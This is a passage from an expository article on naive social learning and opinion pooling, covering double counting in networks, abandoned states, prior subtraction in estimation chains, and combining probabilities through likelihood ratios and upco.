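In one of Dasaratha and He's examples, whether beliefs converge to the truth depends on the exact weights agents give their predecessors. Each agent gives her immediate predecessor a weight of δ, the one before him δ², the next δ³, and so on. If δ = 1/2, the weights add up to just under 1, all earlier signals count equally, and beliefs converge to the truth. With any larger δ the early signals count too much, and with any smaller δ they fade, leaving each agent with too little information. Agents who knew nothing about the network would have no reason to choose exactly 1/2.

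### Why denser links do harm

Suppose now that all links have the same weight q. The weight on each signal is then 1 + q times the weight on the next one, in place of twice. An endless line is as accurate as

1 + 2/q

independent signals, which gives 3 when q is 1. The last column below assumes again that one signal points the right way 70% of the time.

| Link weight q | Equivalent number of independent signals | Probability that the line settles on the wrong state |
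|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 9 | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 21 | 0.8% |

Weaker links help because early agents then act mostly on their own signals, so their actions give later agents more independent information. In dense networks, early actions are nearly copies of one another, and naive agents do not discount them for this. Dasaratha and He prove these results for link weights, but in their simulations the same pattern holds when q is the probability that one agent sees another. In their laboratory experiment, accuracy was also lower in denser networks.

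However, sparse networks learn more slowly. Under Dasaratha and He's formula for finite lines, the fifth agent has the accuracy of only 2.0 signals when q = 0.1, compared with almost 3.0 when q = 1. The eighth agent is the first to be more accurate at q = 0.1 than at q = 1. A group that must decide after a few people have spoken may therefore prefer dense links, even though they limit the accuracy a longer line could reach. At q = 0, sparsity has no benefit because nobody learns from anybody.

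Segregation has a similar effect to sparseness. Dasaratha and He divide the agents into two groups that alternate in the line, with one weight for links within a group and another for links between groups. If both weights are 0.5, the endless line is as informative as 5 signals. Shifting to 0.9 within groups and 0.1 between them raises this to about 5.7. The groups still come to agree, but more slowly, and more signals influence the result. This runs against the usual view that segregation hinders learning, though the gain is modest and depends on agents being able to express exactly how sure they are. If they can choose only between two actions, the groups may disagree forever.

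### Truths that later generations abandon

In all these cases the line goes wrong because its first few signals were misleading. In *Naive Social Learning, Mislearning, and Unlearning*, Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2015) show that naive agents can also lose a truth that their predecessors had already found, a process they call unlearning.

In a version of the model that removes luck, a large generation acts at once in each period and sees only what the previous generation did. Nobody sees how earlier choices turned out. The first generation acts on its private signals, and it is so large that the second can infer the state almost for certain from the proportions choosing each option. The second generation acts on that knowledge, but the third treats each of those confident choices as if it rested on a single weak signal.

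In one example, farmers consider a new seed that suits either salty soil or less salty soil, and nobody knows which. Seventy percent of farms have salty soil. Half of the farmers have private information that is correct 80% of the time, and the other half start with none and stay with the old seed. The new seed actually suits the less salty soil.

1. In the first generation, 19% of farmers adopt the seed. The figure would have been 31% if the seed suited salty soil, so the second generation can tell which soil it suits.
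2. In the second generation, all farmers with less salty soil adopt it, and nobody else does. That is 30% of farmers.
3. The third generation expects to see 19% or 31%, depending on the soil that the seed suits. It sees 30% and concludes that the seed suits salty soil.
4. The 70% of farmers with salty soil now adopt it, to their cost. This is far above either expected figure but closer to 31%, so every later generation keeps the false belief.

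If the seed had suited salty soil, everyone from the second generation on would have known it. The farmers therefore end with the same belief whatever the truth is. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin call a state "abandoned" if beliefs can never settle on it even when it is true.

Abandoned states also arise when everyone has the same preferences. Suppose that project A returns either a high or a low amount and project B returns either nothing or an amount between the two. If A's return is high and B's is in between, the second generation learns this and everyone chooses A. The third generation assumes that each of these people chose A on private information alone. The largest possible gap between the two returns would best explain so many choices of A, so the third generation concludes that B returns nothing. It correctly believes that A is better but overestimates the difference, which harms people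 when they decide how much to invest in A or how long to queue for it.

When agents share preferences and there are more possible states than actions, they must abandon at least one state, because each unanimous choice can support only one belief about the state. The problem does not arise in the model with two states and two actions, where a unanimous choice of the correct action fits the true state better than the false one, so large generations of naive agents continue to believe in the true state.

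The mechanism is easy to follow with large generations, but it also operates when agents act one at a time. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin prove that when each agent sees all earlier actions, beliefs still never converge to certainty in an abandoned state. Learning can then fail either because the true state is abandoned or because misleading early signals draw beliefs away from a true state that is not abandoned.

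### Partial and mixed naivety

Eyster and Rabin acknowledge that total neglect of what others have learned is an extreme assumption. When Rabin, Eyster and Weizsäcker tested a single-file line in the laboratory, three quarters of the participants combined the reports correctly. The theoretical results would matter little if they held only for people who never notice redundancy.

In their later paper on imitation, Eyster and Rabin make a much weaker assumption. Whenever some fixed number of an agent's latest predecessors all raise their log-odds by the same amount, she raises hers by at least 1 + c times that amount. For any c above zero, the line of agents becomes certain of the wrong state with positive probability. The excess compounds from one agent to the next, as it does in Dasaratha and He's networks when the weights add up to more than 1.

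People can meet this condition even if they give each predecessor too little weight. An agent who gives each of ten predecessors' beliefs a quarter of full weight still responds two and a half times as strongly as she should to a shift they all share. Evidence that people favour their own signals over any one other person's therefore doesn't show that they avoid this error.

Eyster and Rabin illustrate the danger with doctors who see which medicines their predecessors prescribed but not whether the patients recovered. A good medicine cures 20% of patients and a bad one 10%. When each doctor treats very few patients, the first medicine followed by a recovery almost certainly stays in use forever, even if doctors give their predecessors' choices much less weight than their own experience. If one medicine in ten is good, that first success comes from a bad medicine 82% of the time.

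The theorem assumes that everyone over-counts and that nobody deliberately subtracts a predecessor whom several others have already copied. It shows only that the probability of false certainty is above zero, and that probability may be tiny when c is small. Not every model of careless inference leads to false certainty. Eyster and Rabin mention one by Guarino and Jehiel in which agents give early signals too much weight but still arrive at the truth.

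Bohren and Hauser (2017), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, find that mild naivety can be harmless. In their model, agents choose between two actions. Some always follow their own signals, while the rest learn from others but overestimate the share of agents who act independently. In a numerical example where the true share is 30%, those who learn from others always learn the true state if they believe the share is below about 48%, but may settle on the wrong state if they believe it is higher.

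A false belief can survive when people overestimate how many others act independently, because they expect a wrong majority to face more dissent than it does. Suppose 70% of people copy others and have all settled on the wrong action, while the other 30% act independently and choose correctly 75% of the time. Then 77.5% of all actions are wrong (the 70% who copy plus a quarter of the remaining 30%). Someone who knows the true shares expects 92.5% agreement if the majority is right and 77.5% if it is wrong, so she can tell that it is wrong. Someone who thinks 60% of people act independently expects 85% and 55%. The observed 77.5% is closer to 85%, so she continues to believe that the majority is right.

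This outcome is compatible with Eyster and Rabin's theorem because agents observe different things in the two settings. Where actions reveal beliefs exactly, the next agent sees the full strength of an inflated belief and inflates it further. With only two actions, an agent who is certain looks the same as one who is barely persuaded, so inflated confidence doesn't build on itself in this way, and the independent agents keep supplying new evidence. How much naivety a group can tolerate therefore depends on how much its members' actions reveal about their beliefs.

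People in real groups are naive to different degrees. Eyster and Rabin note that fully rational members of such a group will work out the truth, but that their presence doesn't stop the naive members from becoming confidently wrong. If people also underrate how much others' actions reveal, this limits their confidence in true and false beliefs equally, so those who could become at most 90% sure of the truth can also become 90% sure of a falsehood.

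Bohren and Hauser compare a group whose members are all equally naive with a group that has the same average naivety, but in which half the members are less naive and half are more naive. The mixed group does at least as well. Its less naive members are less likely to stick with a wrong action, so the actions that the more naive members read too much into are mostly correct. In the numerical example, the difference matters only at intermediate levels of naivety. If members believe on average that 60% of agents are independent, a group with enough variation always learns the state, whereas a uniform group may not. At an average of 40%, both kinds of group always learn it, and at 80% both can fail.

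Mixing people who reason in different ways, not just to different degrees, can have the opposite effect. Bohren and Hauser add agents who assume that everyone else is naive in Eyster and Rabin's sense. These agents try to correct for an error that only some of the others make, and the two groups can become permanently certain of different states even though both saw the same actions.

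## Subtracting the sender's prior before the estimate is passed on

A sender can prevent some double counting because she knows what she believed before the new evidence arrived. In Da Col and colleagues' chain, each agent subtracts her prior from her estimate before sending it, which they call post-processing. Each agent also keeps her own prior from round to round, which they call private-prior learning.

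### From one agent to the next

In Da Col and colleagues' model, the state changes between rounds. Its new value is a times the old one plus a random shock with variance q, where a is between −1 and 1. Before each round, every agent forms her prior from her last estimate. She multiplies the estimate's mean by a to get the predicted mean, and multiplies its variance by a² and adds q to get the predicted variance.

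The first agent then observes the state, with noise of variance s₁. The round continues like this:

1. She updates as usual, so her estimate is (1 − gain) × predicted mean + gain × observation.
2. She subtracts (1 − gain) × predicted mean. This leaves gain × observation, which is gain × (state + observation noise).
3. She sends this number, and relay noise of variance s₂ enters on the way.
4. The second agent divides what she receives by the first agent's gain. She now has state + observation noise + relay noise / gain.

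The second agent can treat the result like a reading from an instrument of her own, though a noisier one than the first agent had. The two noises are independent, so their variances add, and dividing a quantity by the gain divides its variance by the square of the gain. The noise in her reading therefore has variance

s₁ + s₂ / gain²

For example, let the first agent's predicted mean be 20, and let her predicted variance and both noise variances be 1. Her gain is 1/2. She observes 30, so her estimate is 25. She subtracts half of her predicted mean, which is 10, and sends 15. If the relay noise is +1, the second agent receives 16 and divides it by 1/2 to get 32, a reading with noise variance 5. If the second agent's predicted mean is also 20 and her predicted variance is 1, her gain is 1/6 and her estimate is 22.

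The second agent would have gotten the same reading of 32 even if her own predicted mean had been 40. Agents with different priors can therefore learn from each other without adopting each other's beliefs. The sender's predicted mean also includes everything she learned in earlier rounds, so subtracting it removes her old observations along with her original prior. This addresses two of the sources of double counting, the shared prior and the repeated report.

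### Why a confident sender is hard to hear

The removal is exact, in the sense that nothing of the sender's prior remains in the message. But the gain appears in the noise formula as a square in the denominator, so the receiver pays heavily when the gain is small. With both noise variances at 1:

| Sender's gain | Noise variance of the receiver's reading | Its precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
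| 0.5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 17 | 0.059 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 0.0099 |

A sender has a gain of 0.1 when her prior is nine times as precise as her observation. After she subtracts the prior, the message contains her observation scaled down to a tenth, but the relay noise is unchanged. The receiver multiplies the message by ten to restore the scale, which also multiplies the noise by ten. The sender's observation had a precision of 1, but the receiver's version of it has a precision of only about 0.01.

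The loss depends on when the sender's gain is divided out. If the sender did this before transmitting, the relay noise would not be amplified, and the variance would be only s₁ + s₂, which is 2 in every row of the table. The channel would then have to carry the larger number with no more noise than before.

In longer chains the same steps repeat. After the second agent subtracts her predicted mean, what remains is her gain times (state + the noise in her reading). The third agent receives this with new relay noise and divides by the second agent's gain. If rᵢ is the noise variance of agent i's reading and sᵢ the variance of the noise that enters just before her, then

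r₁ = s₁

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ / (gain of agent i − 1)²

Each relay adds noise, so each agent's reading is noisier than her predecessor's. Da Col and Rojas (2026), in *Do Hierarchical Networks Actually Learn?*, compare this to the way resistances add in a series circuit.

The terms grow quickly because a noisier reading gives an agent a smaller gain, which magnifies the next relay noise more. If every agent starts a round with a predicted variance of 1 and all noise variances are 1, the readings of the first five agents have variances of 1, 5, 41, 1,805 and about 3.3 million. The fifth agent's estimate hardly differs from her prior, but unlike the last managers in the firm, she knows how uncertain it is.

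### What happens if the agents skip the step

All the agents in Da Col and colleagues' chain are Bayesian and apply the correction. To see what the correction achieves, suppose instead that the first agent sends her full estimate and a naive second agent treats it as an ordinary observation of the state. Both agents have a predicted mean of 20 and a predicted variance of 1.

Call the difference between the first agent's observation and the predicted mean the surprise. In the example it is 30 − 20 = 10. The first agent's estimate moves by gain × surprise, which is 5. The second agent sees a report that is only 5 above her own predicted mean, and if her gain is b, she moves by b times that. So, apart from relay noise, her estimate moves by

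b × gain × surprise

With the correction and the same b, she would have moved by b × surprise. Without it, the shared prior held the estimate back twice, once in the sender's update and once in the receiver's.

A naive agent would also choose the wrong b, because she treats the sender's posterior variance of 0.5 as the noise variance of the report. Without relay noise, she makes the same error as the second agent in the firm.

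If the relay noise has variance 1, she takes the report's noise variance to be 1.5, so her b is 0.4. When the noise happens to be zero, she moves by 2, while a receiver who makes the correction moves by 1.7. The naive agent now moves slightly too far because she badly underestimates the noise, which has more effect than the shrunken surprise. Her mean squared error is 0.84, close to the minimum of 0.83 that the corrected estimate achieves, but she believes that her error variance is 0.6. In this two-agent case with a common prior, a naive receiver always claims a lower variance than a correct update would give her, even when her estimate is about right.

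### What exact removal needs

**The sender's gain.** An agent who knows a, q, the noise variances and the starting variances can compute all the gains in advance, because they do not depend on the observations. If she has the gain wrong, she misjudges the scale of the state. In the example, a receiver who gets exactly 15 concludes that the first agent observed 18.75 if she believes the gain is 0.8, or 60 if she believes it is 0.25. The error recurs in every round, so further reports do not average it out.

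A receiver who does not know the gain can sometimes recover it from the variances that the sender reports, because

gain = 1 − posterior variance / predicted variance

*Adaptive Temporal Decorrelation of State Estimates* uses a matrix version of this formula for a central computer that receives a radar's successive estimates and their variances, but not its measurements. The computer has a model of how the target moves, so it can carry each estimate forward to get the next predicted mean and variance, then do the subtraction and division itself. In a simulation with a ballistic target, the reconstructed measurements closely matched the originals.

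This calculation requires the variance of the random shocks in the sender's model, which corresponds to q. If the computer does not have this variance, the method uses the value that implies the least new information in each estimate, so it errs towards too little confidence.

If the sender reports no variances, the receiver has to infer the gain from the sender's behaviour. *How to Calibrate your Adversary's Capabilities?* (2019) studies this problem for a defender who wants to estimate the accuracy of an opponent's sensors using only noisy observations of the opponent's actions. According to the paper, the estimation is difficult, and the actions may not be enough to identify the gain.

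An agent's predicted mean, unlike the gains, depends on what she has observed. In a private-prior chain only the sender knows hers, so she has to do the subtraction. In Krishnamurthy and Rojas' chain everyone adopts the last agent's estimate, so the prior is public and the receiver can subtract it. The noise formula is the same in both chains.

A receiver who subtracts a prior mean that is wrong by d gets a reading that is wrong by d × (1 − gain) / gain. At a gain of 1/2, the two errors are equal. At a gain of 0.1, the reading's error is nine times as large, so guessing the prior is especially risky when the sender is confident in it.

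The same requirement holds for beliefs of any shape. To combine two posteriors that share some information, the receiver multiplies the two distributions and divides once by the distribution that represents the shared part. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) gives this as the exact Bayesian rule for combining the outputs of several trackers, but notes that it requires the trackers to send extra information. When each belief is a mixture of several bell curves, the amount of extra data makes the exact calculation infeasible, so the paper uses approximations.

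The subtraction works because the estimate is a weighted average of the predicted mean and the observation, with weights that don't depend on the observation's value. With Gaussian noise, the posterior mean is linear in this way only if the prior is also Gaussian. *Multivariate Priors and the Linearity of Optimal Bayesian Estimators under Gaussian Noise* (Barnes, Dytso and colleagues, 2024) extends this known result to other measures of error. Other combinations of prior and noise can give a linear posterior mean, but *On Conditions for Linearity of Optimal Estimation* (Akyol, Viswanatha and Rose, 2011) proves that each does so for at most one signal-to-noise ratio. That ratio changes from agent to agent, so the best estimate can't be expected to stay linear along a chain unless the prior and the noise are all Gaussian.

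Suppose, for instance, that the state is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the observation noise is Gaussian with variance 1. The posterior mean is the hyperbolic tangent of the observation, which flattens as it approaches −1 or 1. An observation of 1 gives an estimate of 0.76 and an observation of 3 gives 0.995, so no fixed gain fits both. A receiver who knows the curve can still recover the observation by inverting it, but a relay error of 0.001 in the estimate becomes an error in the recovered observation of about 0.002 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. For yes-or-no claims like this one, it is better to subtract the prior in log-odds.

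Agents may also use linear updates when these are not optimal. Da Col and Rojas drop the Gaussian assumption and require only that the noises have known variances and are uncorrelated with one another and with the state. They show that, when the prior is public, the receiver can still subtract a known quantity and divide by a known factor, and that each agent's estimate is the best linear one given the information she keeps. A nonlinear estimate might be more accurate, but these steps still remove the prior exactly.

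The formula s₁ + s₂ / gain² adds the variances of two noises, which is correct only if the noises are uncorrelated. Suppose a single disturbance adds the same noise to the first agent's instrument and to her message. With variances of 1 and a gain of 1/2, the reading contains three times the disturbance, so its noise variance is 9. The receiver assumes 5 and gives the reading too much weight. Da Col and Rojas leave correlated relay noise to future work.

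Subtraction removes only the information in the sender's predicted mean. If the receiver already has the sender's latest observation, subtraction does not remove it, and the receiver counts it twice. This cannot happen in a chain where only the first agent observes the world and each agent hears from one predecessor, but it can happen in networks where the same evidence can reach an agent by several paths.

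### After many rounds

Da Col and colleagues prove that the whole chain settles down. For each agent i, the predicted variance converges to a single positive value p, whatever positive value it started from, and p satisfies

p = a² × p × rᵢ / (p + rᵢ) + q

The fraction p × rᵢ / (p + rᵢ) is the agent's posterior variance, so the equation means that one round of updating and carrying forward leaves p unchanged. The proof takes the agents in order. The first agent's observation noise is constant, so her predicted variance and gain converge by a standard argument about Kalman filters. Once her gain has converged, the noise in the second agent's reading has too, so the same argument applies to the second agent and then the third.

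The paper's numerical example has three agents, with a = 0.95 and with q and all the noise variances equal to 1. The table uses the same formulas to extend the calculation to six agents.

| Agent | Noise variance of her reading | Gain | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 0.38 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 0.23 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 29 | 0.14 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 83 | 0.07 | 6.24 |
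| 6 | 289 | 0.03 | 8.18 |

The paper prints 3.34 for the third agent, but its equation gives 3.24, which is also the mean squared prediction error in its simulation of 1,000 rounds. Someone who received no reports would have a predicted variance of 10.26. The eighth agent's would be 10.22, so she would gain almost nothing from being in the chain.

The theorem depends on the state continuing to change. Random shocks make old knowledge go out of date, which stops the agents from becoming too confident and keeps their gains above zero. If the state were constant, a case Da Col and colleagues exclude, the first agent's gain would fall towards zero as she learned. With a starting variance of 1 and noise variances of 1, her gain in round k is 1/(k + 1), and the second agent's reading has noise variance 1 + (k + 1)². This noise grows so fast that the precisions of the readings add up to only 0.58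 over an infinite number of rounds. The second agent starts with a precision of 1, so his precision can never exceed 1.58, even though the first agent eventually learns the state almost perfectly.

Here it would be better to skip the subtraction. If the first agent sent her full estimates, they would come ever closer to the state, and the second agent could average out the relay noise over many rounds. To avoid double counting, the second agent would have to account for the overlap between reports when working out how confident to be. Subtracting everything already sent removes the repetition that protects the message from noise.

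### The limit on deep chains

However the agents process their reports, a later agent in this chain cannot learn more about the current state from a single round's message than the earlier agents did. This follows from the data processing inequality. If each message depends on the state only through the message before it, the mutual information between the state and the message, which measures how much one reveals about the other, cannot rise from one step to the next. An agent with her own signal would add new information, so the inequality would no longer set this limit.

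Da Col and colleagues infer from the inequality that estimates in sufficiently deep hierarchies must suffer severe losses. The inequality alone does not show this, since it also allows the information to stay constant. The losses come from relay noise. Without it, every agent could recover the first agent's observation exactly, and rᵢ would equal s₁ for every i.

Polyanskiy and Wu (2014), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, prove that such losses are unavoidable under broad conditions. In their chain, Gaussian noise enters at every relay, and the average squared size of each message is limited, so no relay can overcome the noise by sending very large numbers. The information about the original message falls to zero as the chain grows, however the relays are designed.

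The squared correlation between the original value and the final estimate falls at a rate that depends on the design. With linear relays, it shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, and that factor is one half if the limit on the messages equals the noise variance. The agents in Da Col and colleagues' model are linear relays that lose information even faster, because their messages get weaker as their gains fall.

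Nonlinear relays can do far better. In Polyanskiy and Wu's scheme, the first relay reports only whether the original value is above a high threshold, by sending one of two widely separated numbers. Each later relay works out which of the two it probably received and sends a clean copy. The first step discards nearly all the detail, but the squared correlation then falls very slowly, in proportion to log log n / log n for a chain of n relays. An agent who rounds her report to yes or no can therefore get more information through a long, noisy chain than one who passes on her exact estimate.

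## Passing on likelihood ratios instead of probabilities

When a claim is either true or false, a sender can leave her prior out by reporting her likelihood ratio instead of her posterior. Salamon and Rayhawk argue for this practice in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias.

### Ten flips of a coin

In the essay's example, Jane and James both start with a 20% probability that a coin is unfair, and they know that an unfair coin would land heads 75% of the time. Each flips it five times. Jane gets five heads, and James gets four heads and a tail. A head is 1.5 times as probable with the unfair coin as with a fair one (0.75/0.5), and a tail is half as probable (0.25/0.5), so their likelihood ratios are

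Jane: 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6

James: 1.5⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 2.5

The prior odds are 1 to 4. Jane's posterior odds are therefore about 1.9 to 1, or 65%, and James's are about 0.63 to 1, or 39%. If they average these probabilities, they get 52%. But the ten flips together have a likelihood ratio of about 19, which gives odds of 4.8 to 1, or 83%.

The correct answer is higher than either person's because both had found evidence that the coin was unfair. James still thought the coin was probably fair, but his evidence had raised his probability that it was unfair from 20% to 39%. In general, if two people share a prior and have independent evidence, the combined probability is higher than both of theirs when both are above the prior, and lower than both when both are below it.

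If Jane and James tell each other 7.6 and 2.5, neither has to work out the other's ratio from a posterior.

Salamon and Rayhawk suggest asking in conversation what a lukewarm opinion is based on. If someone says that Jack is fairly smart but not extremely smart, she may have seen evidence that he isn't extremely smart, or she may have seen very little evidence and be assuming that he is like most people.

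The two cases can call for opposite responses. Suppose people average 100 on some scale of ability, and this average deserves as much weight as one observation of Jack. You have one observation of 150, so you estimate 125, and your friend estimates 120. If her estimate is based on a single observation of 140, the pooled estimate is (100 + 150 + 140)/3 = 130, and you should raise yours. If it is based on ten observations that average 122, the pooled estimate is 122.5, and you should lower yours.

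The essay also discusses the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to adjust women's scores on the maths part of the SAT, an American college entrance test, towards the average if women's maths ability varies less than men's. Salamon and Rayhawk object that even if this made single scores more accurate, it would cause errors when someone combined several scores, because each would include the same prior. For example, if the average is 500 and the best adjustment turns a single score of 800 into 770, then two scores of 800 justify an estimate of 784, but averaging the two adjusted scores still gives 770.

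### One case under three rules

Suppose that two people share a prior of 20%, and each finds independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The prior odds of 1 to 4 become even odds, so each of them now reports 50%. Here are three ways to combine the reports:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | (50% + 50%) / 2 | 50% |
| Multiply the odds | 1 × 1 = 1 | 50% |
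| Multiply the odds, then divide by the shared prior odds | (1 × 1) / (1/4) = 4 | 80% |

The last result is correct because the prior odds multiplied by both likelihood ratios are 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4. Multiplying the odds without the division counts the prior twice, and the extra factor of 1/4 cancels one person's evidence. With ten such people, the first two rules would still give 50%, but the correct odds would be more than 260,000 to 1.

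Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, named the second rule upco, after the paper's title. They trace the formula to an 1857 article by George Boole on the testimony of witnesses. For two probabilities p and q, it is

combined probability = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Upco is meant as a shortcut for people who cannot carry out the full Bayesian calculation, which requires knowing how likely a colleague is to report each probability if the claim is true and if it is false. Upco gives the same answer as that calculation when a report of q is q/(1 − q) times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This holds, for example, if the colleague started from even odds, updated correctly and has independent evidence.

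Unlike averaging, upco allows agreement to strengthen a belief. Easwaran and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident in a dosage and an equally qualified colleague independently arrives at 96%. Averaging would make the first doctor less confident, whereas upco gives odds of 776 to 1, or 99.9%.

### Why the order of consultation matters

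Averaging also makes the result depend on the order in which a person hears opinions. In another example from Easwaran and colleagues, someone at 30% meets a person at 50% and then one at 80%. If she averages each time, she ends at 60%, but in the opposite order she ends at 52.5%. The philosopher Georgi Gardiner raises this as a problem for the view that people should move towards those who disagree with them. Averaging all three opinions at once avoids this problem, but then she has to keep track of how many opinions her own already contains.

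In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) extend the problem to sources who discuss different claims. Suppose a voter gives candidate X a 40% chance of winning one seat and candidate Y a 50% chance of winning another. She thinks the races are linked, with a 30% chance that both win, 10% that only X wins, 20% that only Y wins, and 40% that neither wins. One columnist gives X an 80% chance, and another gives Y a 60% chance.

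After reading about X, the voter combines the columnist's probability with her own and then adjusts her other beliefs by Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. She leaves unchanged what she would expect for Y if X won and if X lost, and recalculates Y's overall chances from her new probability for X. She then does the same with the column about Y. Her final beliefs are:

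| Rule | X's column first | Y's column first |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | X 60.3%, Y 59.2% | X 61.0%, Y 62.7% |
| Upco | X 75.9%, Y 72.4% | X 75.9%, Y 72.4% |

Under upco, the first column multiplies by 4 the odds of every outcome in which X wins relative to every outcome in which X loses. The second column does the same for Y with a factor of 1.5. The two multiplications give the same result in either order.

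Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that guarantees this among those that meet four conditions:

- If one person is at 50%, the result rises with the other person's probability.
- The result does not jump when a probability changes slightly.
- Swapping the two people's probabilities makes no difference.
- If both people are at 50%, the result is 50%.

Averaging and its geometric and harmonic versions meet all four, so none of these rules can guarantee that the order is irrelevant. The theorem also assumes that the result depends only on the two probabilities, not on the claim or the source of the opinions. Pettigrew and Weisberg do not recommend upco for every situation. For instance, if one person is better informed, swapping the probabilities should change the result.

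The condition about 50% excludes the rule that gave the correct answer of 80% in the earlier case. Pettigrew and Weisberg justify the condition by saying that combining two people's probabilities should not create an opinion if neither person has one. But the two people in that case had each found substantial evidence, which happened to bring them to 50%. According to *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026), Franz Dietrich and Christian List consider a condition of this kind plausible only when people have no shared background information.

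The order also doesn't matter if the receiver divides by the shared prior odds, because this only adds a fixed factor to each multiplication. She must always divide by the original prior odds, not by her latest ones. Pettigrew and Weisberg's argument is therefore a reason to prefer upco to averaging, but not to the corrected rule.

They also show that upco has the same form as a rule that the philosopher Hartry Field proposed in 1978 for learning from the senses. In Field's rule, each experience multiplies the odds by a number that measures how strongly it supports the claim. Upco multiplies by the other person's posterior odds instead, treating them as a likelihood ratio. In Turing's heart-failure case, the colleague who mistook odds of 16 to 1 for a likelihood ratio was using upco. Making such mistakes in a different order gives the same wrong result.

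### When the shared prior is not even

Under upco, a report of 50% leaves the receiver's belief unchanged, a report above 50% raises it, and a report below 50% lowers it. Easwaran and colleagues accept that 50% is the wrong dividing line when people share background knowledge, and they modify the rule accordingly. For two people, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, write the corrected rule in this way:

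combined odds = first person's odds × second person's odds / shared prior odds

Each further report adds another multiplication by the sender's odds and another division by the prior odds.

For example, Easwaran and colleagues imagine friends planning a beach trip in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny. Suppose that two of them consult independent forecasts, and each arrives at a 60% probability of sun. Upco combines these into 69%. But both friends started at 80%, so both forecasts are evidence against sun. The corrected odds are 1.5 × 1.5 / 4 = 0.56, or a probability of 36%, so the friends should not expect sun once they combine their evidence, even though each should expect it based on one forecast.

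The same correction helps when a question has many possible answers. In another of their examples, you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells you that it is either April 8 or April 9, with equal probability. If you apply upco to the question of whether it is April 8, her 50% has no effect and you stay at 1 in 365. Easwaran and colleagues avoid this by applying a general version of upco to all 365 dates at once, which gives the correct 50%. Dividing Alice's odds by the prior odds of 1 to 364 before you apply upco gives the same answer without listing the dates.

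Choosing the right prior doesn't help if the reports concern the wrong claim. Easwaran and colleagues describe a coin that is either fair or lands heads two thirds of the time. Two people have independent evidence about which kind it is, and each gives a 60% probability that the next flip will be heads. Upco combines these into 69%, although no coin of either kind has more than a 67% chance of heads. Their evidence is about the type of coin, so they should combine their beliefs about that and then work out the chance of heads. This gives about 62%. (The paper prints 0.63.)

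### Can people state a likelihood ratio?

Many people have never calculated a likelihood ratio and could not say how much more probable their evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Easwaran and colleagues mention chicken-sexers, who according to philosophical lore can tell male from female chicks but cannot explain how. They doubt that it makes sense to divide such a person's belief into the evidence and her response to it.

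However, a sender can convey the ratio without doing this division, by stating her belief before and after seeing her evidence. If half of all chicks are male and a chicken-sexer is 90% sure that this one is male, her likelihood ratio is 9.

People may misremember their starting probabilities, but a rough ratio can still be better than none. Suppose one of the two people who moved from 20% to 50% mistakenly thinks she started at 30%. She then reports a ratio of 2.3 instead of 4, and her colleague ends at 70% instead of 80%. If he had averaged their probabilities or used upco, he would have stayed at 50%. Someone who can't give a number can often still answer Salamon and Rayhawk's question of whether her opinion of Jack comes from evidence about him or from what most people are like.

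A ratio can also mislead if the sender and receiver understand the claim differently. Jane's five heads give a ratio of 7.6 if "unfair" means that the coin lands heads 75% of the time, but 2.5 if it means 60%.

### Evidence that overlaps

Salamon and Rayhawk warn that multiplying likelihood ratios makes people too confident if the ratios are not independent. In the case with a 20% prior, each person's ratio of 4 might combine a ratio of 2 from a newspaper report that both have read and a ratio of 2 from a private observation. The correct combined ratio is then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, not 16, which gives a probability of 67%. If all their evidence were the same, the combined ratio would be 4, and they should both stay at 50%.

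This overlap is a reason for senders to say where their ratios come from. It is not a reason to prefer posteriors, since they don't reveal the overlap either. If both people state a separate ratio for the newspaper, either of them can leave out the second copy.

### Why the evidence itself can be better

A likelihood ratio summarizes evidence, and two ratios may not contain enough information to work out what the combined evidence shows. Suppose now that half of all unfair coins land heads 75% of the time and the other half land heads 25% of the time. Jane gets five heads and James gets five tails from the same coin. Each has evidence that the coin is unfair, with a likelihood ratio of (1.5⁵ + 0.5⁵)/2, or about 3.8. If they multiply their ratios, they get 14.5, which raises the probability that the coin is unfair from 20% to 78%.

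But five heads and five tails are what we would expect from a fair coin. Whichever way an unfair coin leans, the ten flips have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about 0.24. The correct probability is therefore about 6%. The ratios misled Jane and James because their results are not conditionally independent. If the coin is unfair, Jane's five heads suggest that it favours heads, which makes James's five tails much less likely. They would have noticed the conflict if they had told each other what they saw.

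Hearing the evidence is therefore better when there is time for it. But Salamon and Rayhawk imagine Jane and James in a crowded tavern with no pen or paper, where they can't exchange a full record. In the original example, with only one kind of unfair coin, the two ratios contain all the information they have about whether the coin is unfair. Jane and James could also get the correct answer in the second example by exchanging a separate ratio for each kind of unfair coin.

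### Independent impressions

A sender's current belief often includes what she has heard from other people, and a prior-to-posterior ratio will include it too if she heard it after forming that prior. *Updating on the Credences of Others* gives an example with three people, two at 60% and one at 80%. If the first two tell each other their probabilities and use upco, they both move to 69%. The third person then hears 69% from each of them, uses upco, and ends at 95%, which counts both of their original opinions twice. She would have reached 90% if they had told her those original opinions instead.

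Easwaran and colleagues correct this by giving each of the two later reports half weight, which works here because the two people had pooled their opinions completely. They leave open how to find the right weights when the overlap is partial. If people report what they thought before hearing from others, the receiver doesn't need these weights.

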